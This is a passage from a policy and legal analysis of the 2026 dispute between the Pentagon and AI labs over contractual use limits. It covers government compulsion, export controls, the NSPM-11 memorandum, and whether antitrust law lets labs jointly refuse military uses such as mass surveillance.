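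The government never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the act reaches that far. Lin's findings suggest that an order could have lifted the two limits on the installed model without any work from Anthropic's engineers, because the limits existed only in a contract. That supports the earlier conclusion that compulsion is easy for a few months and hard once a government needs new versions.

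The threat also weakened the Pentagon in court. Lin cited it as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was dangerous, because a company cannot easily be both essential and a saboteur. A government that threatens to compel a supplier and to blacklist it in the same meeting may gain leverage that day but weaken its legal position later.

In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight, as Constantin recounts. Michael was probably describing the same episode when he spoke of export controls imposed within two hours, although he mentioned one model. If so, the legal basis was the government's control over exports, not any purchase.

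Such an order can directly reduce a lab's commercial revenue, so it gives the government more leverage than excluding the lab from Pentagon systems. It can take a model away from foreign customers, but it cannot get the Pentagon a version without use limits. It is better suited to enforcing safety demands, since the government can keep a model off the market until the lab fixes it or hands over test results. If officials also used export controls in a dispute over use limits, a lab would risk most of its business over one contract clause. No court has yet ruled on whether officials could do this.

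### The same clause for every vendor

A government can also make a contract term non-negotiable by rule. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Michael could no longer concede the point without defying Hegseth. This strengthened Michael's bargaining position with Anthropic but made the talks more likely to fail. Before the instruction, the parties had been closer to agreement than the public dispute suggested, as Anthropic had agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

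The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, has drafted a similar clause. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that the draft rules would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A lab that later discovered a use it found intolerable could therefore decline the next contract, but could not withdraw the model it had already supplied.

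A standard clause works best with several suppliers. If all of them need the government's business, none can hold out for better terms, and no official has to explain why one lab got them. With a single adequate supplier, the clause could leave the government without a model or force it to make an exception. OpenAI's experience suggests how exceptions happen. It accepted "all lawful purposes" seven weeks after Hegseth's instruction and still obtained separate language on surveillance.

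### NSPM-11 clause by clause

The White House memorandum of 5 June turned several of the Pentagon's positions into policy for the whole national security apparatus. Its deadlines fell 90 or 120 days later.

| Subject | What the White House ordered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Buying procedures that quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors | 3 October 2026 |
| Control of the system | No company able to block, disable or degrade a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval | No date |
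| Pattern of conduct | Termination of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | No date |
| Waivers | Exceptions of up to one year, reported to the White House within 30 days | No date |
| Autonomous weapons | A revised Directive 3000.09, with yearly reviews | 3 September 2026 |
| Testing | Standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI | 3 October 2026 |

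The clause on several vendors makes switching easier before any dispute begins. It also calls for the most advanced models, which limits how much quality an agency can give up to get a more compliant vendor. An agency that excluded the best lab would fall short of that aim, unless the government had blacklisted the lab.

Anthropic's arrangement would have largely satisfied the clause on control. Lin found that the company could not block, disable or alter an installed Claude, and that the Pentagon approved each new version. OpenAI's blocking software fits the clause much less well, so the clause restricts limits that a lab can enforce more than written limits that it cannot. A lab could comply by handing over the model and trusting the customer to respect its use limits, but that protects the limits poorly.

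The clause is more useful for assurance because it gives officials a reason to insist on notice before a model changes. Testing means little if the supplier can replace the model the next day.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, expects these policies to become contract requirements and highlights the termination clause. The memorandum allows termination "for default", which treats the contractor as having failed and can leave it owing money, as well as "for convenience", which does not. It also covers subcontractors, including labs that supply the government through Palantir or a cloud provider. A single incident should not be enough for termination, since the text requires repeated conduct. But the policies include a ban on AI that embeds "ideological bias", and Trump had already called Anthropic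 a "radical left, woke company". An administration that regards a safety limit as ideology could try to apply the ban to it.

Supplier concentration still matters for waivers. Agencies may keep working with a banned company where the relationship is "necessary", for example in an urgent operation, and the more unusual a lab's model is, the easier it is to argue for an exception. The reported use of Mythos by the National Security Agency and NASA is the sort of case such a rule accommodates. Waivers last at most one year, which gives an agency time to find a replacement, and the Pentagon needed only about 220 days to replace Claude.

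The order to revise Directive 3000.09 could affect how much protection OpenAI's contract provides, because the contract's weapons clause appears to follow whatever the department's policy says. Crowell & Moring thought the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. If the revision relaxed the requirement for human judgment, "any lawful use" would cover more than it did when the labs signed.

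The memorandum also tells commanders to respect privacy and civil liberties and forbids unlawful surveillance, but its final section states that the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A citizen whom an agency monitors in breach of these rules therefore has to rely on some other law, although a supplier that breaks the rules can lose its contracts.

### Who should draw the line

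The D.C. Circuit's majority said that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company can also change its mind, and the government was more troubled by the prospect of "new red lines" than by the two it had lived with. Nguyen argues in Nguyen and Horowitz that Washington cannot replicate the technology or easily stop using it. That strengthens the case for letting officials decide, because a private limit gives a few labs more power the more the state depends on them.

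Anthropic countered that the law was out of date. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a lawful use may be one that no legislature considered. The executive is also a poor judge of its own restraint when it can rewrite the rules it promises to follow. EPIC, a privacy group, criticizes NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The criticism is stronger because the memorandum gives outsiders no way to enforce its promises.

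Rozenshtein, the law professor who made the F-35 comparison and wanted Congress to set the rules, still filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The positions are compatible because one can think that a company should not set limits on the military and also that the Pentagon should respond by buying elsewhere. Lin's ruling rests on the same distinction, which seems right. The public's interest in controlling its army explains why the Pentagon may refuse a supplier's terms, but not why the supplier's other customers should have to leave.

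In Europe the parties would have less law to argue about, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin concludes that a European lab refusing a military use would be relying on its contract, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. The act also gives defence ministries no testing duties to rely on, so they have to write their own assurance terms. With few European labs near the frontier, bargaining power would matter more in Europe than in the United States, unless national governments used powers of their own.

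Suppliers also try to shape the rules. Four technology trade groups filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, although their employers had taken the work Anthropic lost. The trade groups clearly have an interest in the case, since the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk could cover any vendor whose licence restricts how the government uses a product. Anthropic has also drafted its own AI bill, which leaked in October 2026.

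A lab that loses an argument over a contract has good reason to ask Congress for a law, much as Microsoft did over facial recognition. A use limit in a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, so no lab would lose a sale by insisting on it.

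## Whether suppliers can refuse together

Without such a statute, the labs could in principle protect a use limit themselves if every lab with a good enough model refused to sell without it. The Pentagon could leave Anthropic because other labs were willing to sell. If no other lab had been willing, it would have had to accept the limits, force a lab to supply it, or do without their models. But an agreement to refuse would expose the labs to antitrust claims, and they showed little sign in 2026 that they would have kept one.

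### The rule against group boycotts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them as reasonable. A group boycott is an agreement by competitors not to deal with someone, usually until that party accepts their terms. Each competitor could normally refuse on its own without breaking section 1, because the section applies only to agreements.

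The closest precedent for labs jointly refusing a government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). Private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., earned at most $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. About 100 of them did most of this work and had almost no other income. In August 1983 the mayor told them there was no money to raise their pay, so they agreed to stop taking new cases on 6 September, and about 90% of them did. Within ten days officials feared that the criminal courts would collapse. On 20 September the city council raised the rate to $35.

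The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. The justices were willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low, that higher fees had produced better legal representation, and that the city would not have raised them otherwise. None of this excused the agreement. The lawyers had succeeded because hardly anyone else would take the work and the Constitution required the city to provide representation. Governments also gave way to other suppliers when they could not find a substitute in time.

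In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that safety did not excuse an agreement among competitors. An engineers' association had forbidden its members, in its code of ethics, to bid against each other on price, and it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court answered that the Sherman Act assumes competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for one particular industry, though they might be more lenient with AI because its worst risks would fall on people who are not party to any sale.

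### Refusing over a use instead of a fee

Labs that jointly refused to sell their models for mass surveillance would have a better defence than the trial lawyers did, because the lawyers wanted more money and the labs would be giving up revenue. The labs would also still sell to the Pentagon for every other use, so a court might treat the refusal as a dispute over one condition of sale and apply the rule of reason.

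The labs could also cite a 1982 Supreme Court case about black citizens in Mississippi who boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, and in 1990 it explained that the boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves. But the boycotters were customers, whereas the labs are competitors who would refuse together so that none of them loses the sale to a rival. Each lab would therefore benefit from the loss of competition, even if its motives were sincere.

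The lawyers in the 1990 case said they were defending poor people's constitutional right to a lawyer. The justices replied in a footnote that an exemption for sincere constitutional concerns would let government contractors in nearly every field avoid antitrust law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations". Labs that agreed to refuse surveillance work because they thought it violated Americans' privacy rights would make almost the same argument as the lawyers.

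The labs' position would be much worse if they ever accepted money to drop the limit, because they would then have used a boycott to raise their price. A joint refusal is therefore easiest to defend when the labs won't drop the limit at any price, which is also when negotiations are most likely to fail.

Recent legal analysis has focused on agreements to pause AI development, which are legally riskier than agreements on use limits because they restrict what the companies produce. Felstead's main point applies to both. To hold, an agreement needs commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors, and each of these helps a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists. Four patient labs could in theory maintain a joint limit, but only if they would notice a defection. Because the Pentagon's contracts are secret, the labs would have to show each other their terms to detect one,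 and those exchanges would be evidence of an agreement.

A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act is a felony, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. The labs would be refusing the executive branch, which also decides whether to prosecute them. The administration called Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing alone, and it would have had a much more conventional case against several labs that refused together.

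### What the labs may still do

Each lab may adopt the same limit as its rivals if it decides independently. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, similarly told engineers that the ruling against them two years earlier only stopped their association from forbidding competitive bids and did not oblige anyone to submit them. A lab can therefore copy a limit it sees a rival keep, but it can't promise to keep that limit in return for the rival's promise.

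Labs may also lobby together. In 1990 the Supreme Court said that the lawyers' publicity campaign and lobbying of city officials were fully protected, and only the refusal to work was illegal. Labs could jointly ask Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons, but they could not agree to withhold their models until it did.

Published standards carry more legal risk than they appear to, since the engineers' code of ethics was itself the illegal agreement. Vile (2009), in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, notes that Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from the part of the decision that stopped the association from publishing its view that competitive bidding was unethical. A lab that publishes its own policy runs much less risk than an industry body that tells its members what to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a step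 of this kind, in which a lab names the people who can stop a training run or a release without waiting for other labs to do the same. If a lab published its contract terms in the same way, its rivals would learn that it was holding out, and in the Zurich experiment that kind of knowledge made refusal more likely.

Congress could remove the antitrust risk by requiring the conduct, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, or by exempting such agreements from antitrust law. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development" or testing of AI if they notified the Justice Department first and acted only to reduce one of six listed risks. If sued, the companies would have to prove they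 acted in good faith.

The listed risks include theft by hostile states, biological and cyber weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control. They don't include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the bill would not protect a joint stand on Anthropic's two limits. Labs could try to argue that it lets them jointly refuse to help the Pentagon build or deploy an "offensive cyber weapon", because the item covering such weapons has no exception for American ones. But the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them by showing that their refusal would probably increase the listed risks overall.

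### What the antitrust agencies have said

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, including information sharing and new technologies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that guidance would not be enough, since it would not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. The article was written by people who advised on the Schiff–Banks bill and so have a reason to stress the gap, but it is right about who can sue.

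Officials have shown little sympathy for the labs. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration then called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

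Not every lawyer thinks the labs need an antitrust exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes already leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that the question was still being debated in November. The disagreement is mainly about safety research and the pace of releases. An agreement to refuse a government customer would be harder to defend than an agreement on either, because the government would be the obvious victim and has its own prosecutors.

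### What the labs and their staff did in 2026

| Step | What anyone promised | Did a lab give up a sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter by Google and OpenAI staff, February | The companies promised nothing | No. OpenAI reached its classified deal a day later and Google about two months later |
| OpenAI's request that every lab get its terms | Nothing binding | No. OpenAI already had its deal |
| Court briefs for Anthropic, from March | Support in court, with no commitment about the signatories' own contracts | No |
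| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | To share information on safety and security | No |
| Statements on the pace of development, September | Access for outside evaluators, and support for slowing down | None is publicly known |

The staff letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came closest to proposing that suppliers refuse together. Its signatories accused the government of playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would "give in" (WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*). They asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing mass domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

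The signatories identified a real mechanism, since the Zurich players also gave in more readily when they expected their rivals to. The letter may have been the best response available, because employees can tell each other and the public what they think without committing their employers to anything. But if the executives had agreed with each other to do what it asked, their agreement would have closely resembled a group boycott.

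Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed by 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Separately, more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits (The Decoder). OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. Neither company withdrew from its talks with the Pentagon.

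xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and this was the most important gap in any common front among suppliers. Even if a letter from Google and OpenAI staff had led both companies to refuse, the Pentagon could still have turned to Grok, although it would have given up some quality and had a weaker position in later negotiations. Antitrust law was therefore not the only obstacle to a common front, and may not have been the main one.

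OpenAI's conduct in the same week shows that sharing a principle can commit a company to very little. On 27 February, Altman said that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) predicted that the Pentagon might resist OpenAI's plans for enforcing them. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon that night. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that Altman had been negotiating the deal while he made his public statements.

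OpenAI also said it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. This was a lawful way to seek a common standard, because OpenAI was asking the government and needed no agreement with its rivals. If the Pentagon had agreed, no lab could have won business by offering to drop OpenAI's limits. However, the Pentagon, as the buyer, would have set the standard, and OpenAI already had its own deal, so it risked nothing by asking.

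Fortune called the court brief by OpenAI and Google employees an unusual show of solidarity between rivals' staff. The companies gave up little, since they kept their contracts. A company can support a competitor's lawsuit without refusing the work that the competitor lost.

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's standing body for safety cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Since early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to share information about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that even on this issue members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" and had not discussed how to counter the copying.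 This cooperation protects the labs' sales, and nobody has reported that the forum discussed limits on government use. SpaceX's AI business, which makes Grok, is not a member.

The labs went furthest toward acting together in September, over the pace of development. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow the improvement of its most capable models and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman promised the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but left the details open, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for one (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). OpenAI's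 policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. They want triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and they treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses (Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

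The plaintiffs' case has an obvious weakness, since executives who praise an essay have not clearly agreed to do anything. OpenAI and Google were also both selling stronger models by mid-November, which is some evidence against a slowdown, although one that began in September might not affect releases so soon. But the suit shows that labs can be sued over public statements alone. A chief executive who said "we will refuse if the others do" about a Pentagon contract would give plaintiffs clearer evidence of an offer to coordinate than anything in Amodei's essay.

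### Should a few companies hold one line?

If the labs did manage to refuse together, a few unelected executives would decide what an elected government may do with a technology it cannot easily replace. This objection is much stronger against a joint refusal than against Anthropic's, because a government refused by one lab can buy from another, and that lab has decided only what happens to its own product. If every capable lab refused, their terms would have much of the effect of a law that voters could not repeal.

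Critics of the labs' other joint projects have made similar complaints. ProMarket mocked a planned AI security alliance as a private league of corporations guarding the world, without government oversight, from a risk they had created. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse". Such suspicion would be reasonable here too, because labs organised well enough to maintain a use limit together could also agree to refuse government testing, which would weaken assurance.

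Defenders of a joint refusal can reply that withholding a product is not governing, because Congress could still pass a law, a president could try to compel supply, and the military could run an open-weight model. A joint refusal would move the dispute out of confidential negotiations and into Congress, where critics of both sides have said it belongs. The government also bargains as a bloc, since Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the same "any lawful use" clause, so sellers might seem entitled to respond together.

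The courts rejected a version of that last argument in the trial lawyers' case. The appeals court held, in a passage the Supreme Court quoted, that the city's preference for paying every lawyer the same rate did not make the boycott less anticompetitive. Another reason to treat the two sides differently is that voters can punish a government that imposes a bad clause.

The reply is more convincing for a short, public refusal of one named use while legislators decide than for a permanent agreement whose terms the labs could widen. An exemption could require refusals to be short, public and limited to one use, and the Schiff–Banks bill already requires notice of the exact restriction and the risk it addresses. But that notice is confidential and goes to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch the labs would be refusing. Such an exemption would mainly protect the labs from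 private lawsuits over limits the executive branch was willing to tolerate. To protect a limit the executive branch opposed, Congress would have to approve the labs' refusal over the executive's objections, and it would be simpler for Congress to ban the use itself.
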